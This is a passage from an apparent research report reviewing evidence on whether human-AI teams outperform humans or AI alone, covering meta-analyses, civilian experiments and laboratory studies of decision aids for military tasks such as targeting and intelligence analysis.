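As an AI improves, it becomes harder for a person to add anything. If the AI in the reliance example were right 95% of the time instead of 85%, a battle manager who rejects 80% of the wrong advice would have to accept 87% of the right advice to break even.

In the signal detection model, suppose the AI's sensitivity rises from 2 to 4 while the battle manager's stays at 1.5. The AI alone is now right 97.7% of the time. The battle manager stops being useful when the correlation between their errors and the AI's reaches 0.375, down from 0.75. If their errors are fully independent, the best combination is right 98.4% of the time, which removes more than a quarter of the AI's remaining mistakes. Weighting the two judgements equally would give 97.4%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

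Amin and colleagues studied what happens to a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when it is not. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With the settings they use in their graphs, synergy occurs:

- at 45% overlap, as long as the AI has less than about 1.5 times as much evidence as the person;
- at 67% overlap, only if the AI has between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as much;
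- above 75% overlap, never.

When the person's evidence and the AI's overlap by 67%, an AI with too little evidence makes the person's judgement worse than it would be alone, because counting the shared evidence twice does more harm than the new evidence does good. An AI with enough evidence does better without the person, and an AI that keeps improving always reaches that point eventually if the person keeps double-counting. But a person who weighted all the evidence perfectly would always improve on the AI's judgement.

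A better AI model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. In this analysis, the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI extracts more from the same data, because it picks up evidence the staff already have and evidence they lack in the same proportions. Giving the AI a new sensor could reduce the overlap, and so could having the staff spend their time on sources the AI cannot read. Training people to recognise shared evidence would also help, by reducing double-counting.

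### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the person forms an independent judgement. Under time pressure, a battle manager may look at the AI's ranked list before thinking about the problem, and then the team has no second opinion to combine with the AI's. Requiring the person to judge first, as in the medical studies, would protect that independence but take time, and neither model accounts for the effects of delay.

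The models also treat errors as accidents, but an enemy may use decoys to cause them. A decoy that fools both the battle manager and the AI makes their errors coincide in the cases that matter most to the enemy, so a correlation measured in peacetime could be much too low. But a decoy designed to fool software may be obvious to a person, who would then be worth more to the team than their peacetime record suggests.

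The calculations also use fixed accuracies and correlations. But in a war, the task changes as the enemy changes tactics, and the software changes with each update. A staff that has learned to reject the AI's advice about one kind of missile may keep rejecting it after an update corrects the fault.

A military staff has many people and often several AI tools, but most existing formal work covers one person and one AI, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. If five officers consult the same AI, their opinions may look independent when they are closer to a single opinion. The models also leave out discussion. Guo and colleagues exclude it from their limits on synergy because people and AI that exchange arguments can produce an answer that neither had at the start. A planner who argues with a language model might therefore reach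 a better course of action than either would have proposed alone, even if their initial errors were highly correlated.

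## What reviews of civilian experiments found

In civilian experiments, people using AI usually do better than people working alone. But on average they do worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Two large reviews found this, one covering mostly older AI systems and the other generative AI.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, preregistered theirs, meaning they set their rules for choosing studies in advance. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only three-arm comparisons. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments and 370 results, because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways.

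To compare results measured on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person), with a correction for small samples. In the earlier example, the battle manager scored 75 alone, the AI 85 and the team 82. If battle managers' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team's g would be about 0.7 against the human and −0.3 against the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

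The real averages were close to those in the example:

- against the better of human and AI, g was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07);
- against the human alone, g was 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74).

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. This figure may be too high. Less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when journals publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI working alone.

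The results also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Of the 315 results for accuracy on decision tasks, the team scored higher than both the human alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%.

### When teams did better than either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table shows how the team compared with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

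| | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creating something | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
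| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

The benefit of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, so the team did worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, so the team showed synergy, doing better than either people or the AI alone.

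Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that people mostly keep their own answers. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and someone who rarely changes their answers will score close to what they would have scored alone. A few useful corrections from the AI are then enough for synergy if the person was already better than the AI, but not if the AI was well ahead.

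The gain over unaided people followed the opposite pattern, at 0.74 when the AI was better alone and 0.40 when the human was. A strong AI therefore helps augmentation but hurts synergy, at least when the two are combined as they were in these experiments.

Creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, gave better results than decision tasks. With only 34 results, the average effect for creative tasks could still be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine work that AI does well.

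A more recent medical experiment fits this idea. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care written by doctors, by AI, and by AI with a doctor's revisions. Healthcare professionals rated the texts for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the revised drafts scored 4 or higher, against 65% of the doctors' own texts and 53% of the unrevised AI texts.

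### Language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

Human-AI teams again did better than the human alone (g = 0.53, range 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the human and the AI was better alone (g = −0.35, range −0.52 to −0.18, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments). This is disappointing because the 2024 review had shown possible signs of progress, with the average rising from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023.

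Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new review also tested the AI alone. The other 88% cannot be used to measure synergy, and the 54 may not be typical. Using AI agents in the review also adds some risk of error. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers themselves, and a second AI system, from a different developer, found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30.

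Both reviews also count faster completion as better performance, so their averages mix speed with quality. This matters little for the decision tasks in the 2024 review, because nearly all of them were scored on accuracy. But the 2026 review's average for augmentation does not by itself show that people make better decisions with generative AI.

Medicine is one of the closer civilian parallels to military work, because in both, trained professionals make decisions with serious consequences. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. The two that measured diagnostic accuracy together suggested that clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to be useful. Three studies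 of speed showed no overall difference. In studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI, the clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone.

People can leave much of an AI's ability unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which researchers gave 50 doctors up to six written cases each and gave half of the doctors access to a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

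Other experiments with language models have gone better. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. The stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 71% of the time and the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, 39%. With either model, people did better than they had alone and better than the model did alone. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people, the gain over working alone was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. (Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are augmentation in the sense used here. The evidence of synergy is that the teams also beat the models.)

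People improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, but could not reply to it. On average, those teams also did better than either the people or the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

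This suggests that being able to question an AI makes its mistakes less harmful. However, the two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, and those differences could also explain the result. If questioning does help, a ranked list of weapons is a poor format for a decision-support system, because a battle manager can accept or reject the list but cannot ask about it.

### Dividing up the work

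In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the task between the person and the AI. Their four results had an average g of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

In one experiment, an AI system learned to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify each one. It classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the person's and passed the rest to the person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the person alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another experiment, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while those that people wrote from scratch scored 5.8.

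In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour between human and AI had better results than those without, whether the team was compared with the human alone or with the better of the two. They describe this finding as exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers tested several features without correcting for the chance that some would look important by luck.

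For match effectors, the software might work out which weapons are in range and available, while the battle manager judges the risk to civilians. Neither would then have to check the part that the other does better. But someone has to know in advance which of them is better at each part, and the enemy's actions may change that.

### Explanations and feedback

Designers often add explanations, hoping that people will notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. The 2026 review found that explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, but reported no such association with synergy.

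Explanations could produce this pattern by making people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall recommendation, 63.9% when they also saw explanations, and 66.9% when they saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. These gains came from following the AI more often, and participants became no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

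Across the experiment, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to do better than accepting all the advice, which would have been the right choice in 75% of cases.

One reason may be that people in experiments seldom learn whether the AI was right. In December 2025, another group of researchers published a reanalysis of all 74 papers in the 2024 review. They recorded features the original analysis had left out, such as practice rounds, the number of decisions each person made, and outcome feedback (telling participants the correct answer or how well they did). Participants received outcome feedback during the main task in only 98 of the 370 results.

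Synergy was somewhat higher when participants received feedback. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also received feedback and with negative synergy when they did not. This makes sense because an explanation gives people something to check, and feedback lets them learn whether their checks work. For example, a battle manager might learn that the software is usually wrong when its explanation relies on a single radar track.

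The evidence for this is still weak, and the researchers call the overall difference tentative. The 98 results come from only ten studies, and more than a third come from the experiment with one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed. When they treated its questions as a sample from a larger set, the finding that teams beat both people alone and the AI alone held for judging product reviews but not for logic problems. Feedback also did not stop people in that experiment from following the AI's wrong advice.

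The comparison is also across different experiments, and those with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Only three of the ten studies reported how results changed from one decision to the next, which is the most direct sign of learning. The researchers did, however, find learning in three datasets they examined more closely. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive feedback or not and measures all three arms.

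### Would military teams do better or worse?

The civilian experiments were very unlike military operations. All 370 results in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online settings in which people did one task at a time. For half of the results, participants made 30 decisions or fewer, and 332 came from single-session experiments. Nearly half came from experiments with crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online jobs. A battle manager, by contrast, may work with the same crew and software for months, and has to follow several aircraft while talking on the radio.

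Training should help people gain from AI to some extent. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Trained people can also gain from AI in a task that unfolds as they work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it.

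But these gains are measured against unaided people. In the 2024 review, experts and non-experts working with AI both averaged −0.23 against the better of the human or AI alone. Expertise probably helps with synergy only where it makes the person better than the AI on some identifiable part of the task. In the experiment with conversations, the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with a model. People who were better at inferring what the model knew benefited more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An air force that picked its best unaided battle managers to work with AI might therefore miss some of the best users.

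Long experience with one system should help too, if crews find out when it was wrong. An exercise can provide this feedback, because the organisers know what every simulated aircraft was and can review the crew's decisions afterwards. In combat, feedback is slower and less complete. A crew that shoots down an aircraft may never learn whether it was hostile, and if the same software assesses the results of the strike, it may repeat the original mistake.

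Military crews may also have information that the software lacks, whereas participants in most of the civilian experiments knew little beyond what was on the screen. The extra information should help military teams, though less where the staff and the AI work from the same database.

The type of task also matters. Drafting a course of action is a creative task, while choosing a weapon from a ranked list is a decision. If the civilian pattern holds, the same headquarters could see synergy in planning but not in targeting. However, the evidence for creative tasks comes from work such as writing and summarising, and raters can judge whether a text is clear and accurate much more easily than whether a plan will work against an enemy.

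Other differences should make military teams do worse. A battle manager handling several problems at once has less attention for checking advice than a participant with one question on the screen. An enemy will also try to make the software fail, whereas the AI in a typical experiment stays about equally accurate throughout.

The earlier model of a battle manager who is right 75% of the time shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the AI is right 85% of the time, that its errors are independent of the battle manager's, and that when the two disagree the battle manager accepts 80% of the AI's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The team is then right 85.3% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. If decoys cut the AI's accuracy to 60% but the battle manager's own judgement and rates of accepting advice stay the same, the team is right only 69% of the time, less often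 than the battle manager alone.

Some of these differences favor military teams and others work against them, and the civilian experiments cannot show which matter most. The averages are therefore a poor forecast for any military team. They are better evidence against assuming synergy, which did not appear on average even in simple conditions where nobody was trying to deceive the AI.

Average performance may also be the wrong test. A referee of an early version of the 2024 review, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, pointed out that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare errors with very serious consequences. A team could be slightly less accurate than the AI on average and still be the better choice if it made fewer errors such as shooting down an airliner. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and added a passage recommending measures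 that account for the severity of different errors.

The referee's point is a good reason to keep people involved only if they do catch those errors, and the reviews provide little evidence either way because most of the experiments were too small. If 100 people make 30 decisions each, an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions will come up about three times.

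## Laboratory experiments on military tasks

Researchers have also tested decision aids on simulated military tasks, such as protecting a convoy or answering a commander's questions about an attack. These tasks are closer to a battle manager's work than most of the civilian tasks, because participants have to follow a changing situation or read a lot of material under time pressure. In some experiments, people did better with the aid than without it. But no experiment measured all three of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, so none can establish synergy.

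### Pointing out missed events

The simplest aids only show a commander where to look. Researchers at Texas A&M University tested one in a simulated command post, where each participant had to get a convoy through hostile territory. Simulated operators flew drones to search for enemy missiles, and a simulated strike team destroyed the ones they found. The participant followed this on three 70-inch screens and gave orders on a touchscreen table, such as to hold the convoy or send it by another road. Twice in each trial, the researchers took the participant away to do another task and brought them back just as a decision was due.

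An eye-tracker follows the participant's gaze on the main screen. If the participant does not look at an important event, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, a message appears or part of the screen flashes red. The software does not recommend any action.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested these cues on 25 students, most of them with military training. Each student did one trial with the cues and one without. The score, out of 100, depended on the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and how many late air strikes the student reported (15%). On average, students scored significantly higher with the cues. But the improvement appeared only among those who had the cues in their second trial, while those who had them in their first scored about the same in both.

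The researchers suggest that the cues help most once people know the task. A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues both help. Suppose practice adds five points to the second trial, and the cues add five points to whichever trial has them. Students who start without the cues then improve by ten points. Students who start with them lose five points without the cues but gain five from practice, so their scores stay the same. Averaging over both orders cancels out the effect of practice, and performance was still better with the cues on that average.

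However, 22 of the 25 students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers think the cues may have influenced them unconsciously, but did not test this. The cues made no significant difference to how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. With only one sensible option, the median time was four seconds without the cues and five with them. With several options, it was 11 seconds without the cues and seven with them.

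In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (military shorthand for command, communications and intelligence systems), Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026) added a beep and a spoken message to a flashing box, because a commander facing another screen would miss the box. Thirty-five cadets and student veterans each did one trial with visual cues only and one with both visual and sound cues. Nobody did a trial without cues, so the experiment cannot show whether either aid is better than none.

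Participants noticed 64% of major events without prompting in the trial with sound, compared with 46% in the trial with visual cues only. The difference is surprising because no cue had yet appeared for those events. The researchers suggest that the occasional sounds kept people more alert, though they did not measure alertness.

Better detection does not seem to have brought faster decisions. The software also gave a cue when a participant noticed an event but did not act on it promptly. Participants missed fewer events with sound, but cues appeared about equally often in both trials, so participants probably noticed more events that they then failed to act on promptly. The researchers did not time these decisions directly.

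Noticing an event is only the first step in making a decision. One student in the experiment without sound described seeing a message that a drone had been destroyed, checking the map to see whether it had been covering a critical area, and then working out whether to move another drone. The cue helped the student only with noticing the loss.

The sound cues raised scores by about nine points out of 100, but this result is fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it comes from a statistical model the researchers chose after trying many combinations of eye-movement measures. The model adjusts for eye movements that the sounds may have changed. It also treats each participant's two trials as if they came from different people.

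In both experiments, the score mixes speed with quality. A participant can gain points by finishing sooner even if the convoy takes more damage, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better decisions.

A 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues, described by Jei and colleagues, compared two ways of highlighting military scenes for intelligence work. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted a smaller set of the most relevant things, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the important elements better with the selective aid. But a selective aid has to pick out the right things, and people may overlook anything it leaves out.

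### Answering questions from a pile of reports

The clearest evidence of augmentation on a military task comes from Germany. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 soldiers aged 20 to 33 had to brief a commander on the April 2017 gas attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. They received 50 news articles that mentioned Syria and poison gas, only about a third of which were directly useful. They had 25 minutes to answer questions and five more to judge how likely various claims were.

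The researchers randomly assigned 14 of the soldiers to use deepCOM, a tool based mainly on a language model. It answers typed questions and gives its sources, summarises articles, and picks out names, places and dates. The other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. The answers that counted as correct came from seven experienced analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took an average of three hours and 49 minutes.

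Soldiers with the AI scored 18.2 on average, and those without it scored 11.5. This difference is a Hedges' g of about 1.0, larger than the average of 0.64 in the 2024 review of civilian experiments. But because there were so few soldiers, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.8.

The AI helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". On questions that needed an argument, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Some of those questions came near the end, when both groups were running out of time, so time pressure as well as complexity may explain the result.

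One trick question asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. Another asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the correct answer could be that there were none. The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to answer the question. This is a serious fault in an intelligence tool, since a commander often needs to know that there is no evidence for something. To correct such an error, a soldier has to notice that the passage, though it comes from a real article, does not answer the question.

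The AI also seems to have improved the soldiers' understanding of the attack. When soldiers estimated how likely each claim was, those with the AI came about 18% closer to the experts' estimates than those without it. For example, the experts thought it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Soldiers with the AI mostly agreed, while those without it rated this, on average, as only unlikely.

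Soldiers with the AI made better judgements than those without it but were no more confident in them. This is reassuring, because a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy could discourage people from checking. Both groups were less confident than the experts, perhaps because they knew they had not had time to read everything.

The experiment provides little evidence about speed because the researchers gave both groups the same half hour. In that time, the soldiers with the AI gave better answers than those without it. The soldiers who used the AI thought it could make analysis faster, and Nitzl and colleagues suggest that it saves time because the experts took much longer than the half hour allowed.

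The researchers could also have typed the questions into deepCOM and scored its answers. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether the soldiers improved on the AI's answers or passed them on unchanged.

### Testing analysts and AI separately

In a Brazilian Air Force study, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested analysts alone and an AI system alone, but not the two together. Their system answers questions from military manuals and runs on a laptop without an internet connection, because analysts cannot send classified material to an outside service.

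The system can take images as well as text, but the test consisted of ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas. Four image analysts, each with at least four years' experience, answered them with the manual open. Three got every question right and the fourth got eight right, taking 26.5 minutes on average.

The system also got eight right, in 7.1 minutes. The abstract describes this as matching "the human score", but it matches only the lowest of the four human scores, which averaged 9.5. An analyst who already gets everything right can only lose accuracy by following the system. The test was therefore too easy to show much improvement in accuracy, and any benefit would have to come from saving time.

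The system saves less time when it gives reasons. It took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer and 20.3 minutes with a justification of two to four lines, which is longer than the fastest analyst needed for the whole test. Another model took 38 minutes. Analysts need the justification to check an answer, and reading it takes additional time.

The smallest of the three models got seven of ten questions right when it gave only letters and five when it had to justify its answers. With so few questions, this difference may be chance, and the settings also differed. All three were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models on faster hardware should reduce the delay.

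The researchers also asked the analysts to write a report on a reconnaissance image by hand, and the analysts rated the task's mental demand as six out of seven. The researchers plan to repeat the task with the AI's help. This would test whether the system reduces the analysts' workload, but testing for augmentation would also require an independent measure of the reports' quality.

### Showing what the machine is doing and why

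Military researchers were studying how machines should explain themselves well before language models. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues proposed a model of what an "agent", meaning software or a robot that chooses actions to reach a goal, should show the person working with it. They called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. It has three levels, which for the match-effectors software might look like this:

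- what the agent is doing: it recommends firing two missiles from a destroyer;
- why: the nearest fighter is short of fuel;
- what it expects: an 80% chance of destroying the target within four minutes, or less if the radar track is wrong.

Chen and colleagues based these SAT levels on Endsley's three levels of what an operator knows, which are perception, comprehension and projection. The SAT levels describe what is on the screen. A display can include all three kinds of information without the operator understanding any of it, so researchers still have to test the operator.

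*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Chen's group, describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display and answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its actions better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its plans and reasons. Perception did not differ between the displays, and also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further improvement. The effects were modest, with the display explaining about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

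The questions covered only the robot. Someone can know where a robot is going and why, and still miss an ambush. Reading about the robot could even distract them from the ambush, so researchers need to measure awareness of both the robot and the wider situation.

### Choosing between plans

The strongest support for the SAT model comes from planning tasks. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to send a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. An agent recommended two plans, ranked first and second. One display gave only basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also gave predictions and their uncertainty.

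Participants did eight missions with each display. In three of every eight, outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, made the agent's recommendation wrong. Participants performed better as the display showed more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. According to the 2018 review, the participants were college students, and they were also best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had the fullest display. Such calibrated reliance was rare in the civilian experiments.

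The same review describes a repeat of the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, in which people again did best with the fullest display but took longer to respond. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. They were more accurate when they could see the accuracy of its sensors and the classifier's uncertainty, but they were also slower and had a heavier workload. This delay matters less to a planning staff with an afternoon to decide than to a battle manager with two minutes.

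Participants in these planning experiments, unlike those in most civilian ones, had the advantage of information that the agent had failed to take into account. An explanation could help them see what the agent had missed. For example, if an agent's reasons for a plan do not include the commander's order to keep a road open, the operator knows to check whether the plan follows that order.

The researchers chose when the agent would fail, so we know that it was right on its own in five of every eight missions, or 62.5%. The experiment could show which display worked best and, in principle, whether the team beat the agent. But it did not test people planning without the agent, so it could not show whether they were better off with it.

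### When more explanation made operators worse

Another Army experiment found that a little more explanation could undo the benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulation while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. The participants, whose average age was 21, came from the University of Central Florida and the local community.

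When a map icon warned of possible trouble ahead, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Its suggestions were right 66% of the time. A commander sent messages reporting whether the trouble was real or had cleared, so participants who kept up with them could recognize the wrong suggestions.

RoboLeader gave one group of participants only a suggestion, a second group a suggestion with a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", and the third group a suggestion with both the reason and the age of the information, such as "dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

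Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions and chose better routes than those who were not shown it, without reporting a higher workload. But participants who also saw the age of the information performed about as badly as those who got no explanation.

The problem was probably that participants found the age hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or may still be there, and a busy participant who cannot tell which may accept the detour. Operators still need to know when information is out of date, so leaving out the age is not a good solution. A clearer display might show that the fog report is an hour old and that the agent has not confirmed it since.

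The two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that performed best. But in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust and performance rose together. A high trust rating is therefore poor evidence that a tool helps, because people may trust a tool either after checking it or after they have stopped checking it.

Wright and colleagues then repeated the experiment with information about the proposed detour as well as the original route. This time, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions. When the age of the information was added, people again performed worse. They also decided faster, which suggests that they thought less before accepting.

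The effect of explanations also depended on the person. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire measuring how likely they were to rely too much on automation. Without an explanation, high and low scorers were about equally complacent. With one, low scorers did better than high scorers. According to the 2018 review, this was mainly because explanations seemed to make the high scorers do worse. An average over all participants would hide this difference. If it holds for soldiers, one display may not suit everyone in a crew.

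As with the planning agent, we know how accurate RoboLeader was on its own. Someone who accepted every suggestion would be right 66% of the time. Accepting 90% of the good suggestions and rejecting half of the bad ones would raise that to 76%, better than the agent alone. But a careful person who read the commander's messages might have done just as well without RoboLeader.

An earlier RoboLeader experiment did include people working without it. As Wright and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues found in 2010 that RoboLeader helped people finish their missions sooner but did not help them detect more targets. In a later experiment, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve awareness or performance, and in some cases people did worse when it had the most autonomy.

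### Explanations from language models

The researchers wrote RoboLeader's short messages in advance, and the reasons in them were the actual basis for its suggestions. A language model writes its own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an operator can find no fault with an explanation and accept a bad recommendation.

Tools such as deepCOM partly avoid this problem by showing the source text, which a soldier can check. deepCOM's designers also found that summaries were more reliable when the model shortened the original sentences instead of using its own words, because it added less from its training data. But the source text helps only if the soldier reads it closely, as the two trap questions illustrate.

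Language models also make it easier for the operator to reply. The 2018 review argued that explanations should go both ways. For example, an operator who knows that one of the agent's constraints no longer applies should be able to tell it to ignore that constraint and plan again. The review suggested adding a chat box, but noted that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could read ordinary language well, as current language models can. In the civilian experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, people who could question a model did better even on questions that it got wrong by itself. A useful military test would compare staff who can question the AI with staff who can only read its explanation, and count how often each group catches the AI's mistakes.

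### Perception, comprehension, projection and decisions

The table sets out what the main experiments compared. The eye-tracker only gives cues, so it has no solo score on the task.

| | Participants | Human alone | AI alone | Team | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cues (Jei and colleagues) | 25 | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Augmentation |
| Visual or sound cues (Jei and colleagues) | 35 | No | Not applicable | Yes | Which cues work better |
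| News articles (Nitzl and colleagues) | 29 | Yes | No | Yes | Augmentation |
| Manual test (Dantas and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Human or AI better alone |
| Vehicle planning (Mercado and colleagues) | Students | No | Right 62.5% of the time | Yes | Best display; team against AI |
| Convoy routing (Wright and colleagues) | 60 in the first experiment | No | Right 66% of the time | Yes | Best display; team against AI |

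The two experiments on cues do not establish that cues improve perception. In one, sound cues helped people notice more events than visual cues alone, but the experiment did not include people without cues. The other did, and people with cues had a better overall score, which could come from better perception or from something else.

The evidence is strongest for comprehension. Soldiers with deepCOM gave better answers than soldiers without it and judged the evidence more like the experts did. But this was a written task about past events, and a battle manager has to understand events as they happen and may have to act before all the reports arrive.

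There is even less evidence on projection. The squad robot's display helped people predict what the robot would do next, but a commander needs to predict what the enemy will do. An AI could forecast its own actions accurately and still be badly wrong about the enemy's.

The planning and convoy experiments show that some displays can help people reject bad recommendations. Both compare displays with each other, so they are better evidence on how to design an aid than on whether to use one. The eye-tracking experiment compares aided with unaided people, but its score combines speed with how well they protected the convoy.

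### Small samples and junior participants

Experiments with small samples can easily miss a real benefit or exaggerate it. If AI improves performance on a military task by 0.64 standard deviations, the civilian average, an experiment with groups of 14 and 15 would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. The measured difference would have to be at least 0.76 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant improvement would be an overestimate. The deepCOM result may well be too high for this reason.

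Most of the participants were students, cadets or junior soldiers, and they used the aid for a few hours at most. Nitzl and colleagues expect experienced analysts to see even more value in their tool, but in civilian studies of augmentation, people gained less from AI when they were already better than it. The Brazilian analysts had little room to improve their accuracy, since three of them got full marks without help.

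Experienced analysts are hard to recruit. Dantas and colleagues say that very few people have the training and clearance for the work they studied. Researchers could get more data from a small group by having each analyst do many cases, some with the AI and some without, and by varying the order to separate the effect of the AI from that of practice.

Adding an AI-alone arm is much easier when the AI can do the whole task, because researchers can give it the same questions and score its answers the same way without recruiting more participants. When an aid only points things out, as the eye-tracker does, it is more useful to compare it with a simpler alternative, such as an alarm that sounds for every event whether or not the commander has seen it.

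## Experiments on how automation erodes awareness

A person who monitors an automated task instead of doing it loses awareness and recovers more slowly when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, a battle manager who works with good software for months may gradually stop checking its recommendations and stop tracking every aircraft, since they no longer need to. If the software then fails while a bomber is approaching, they have to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do.

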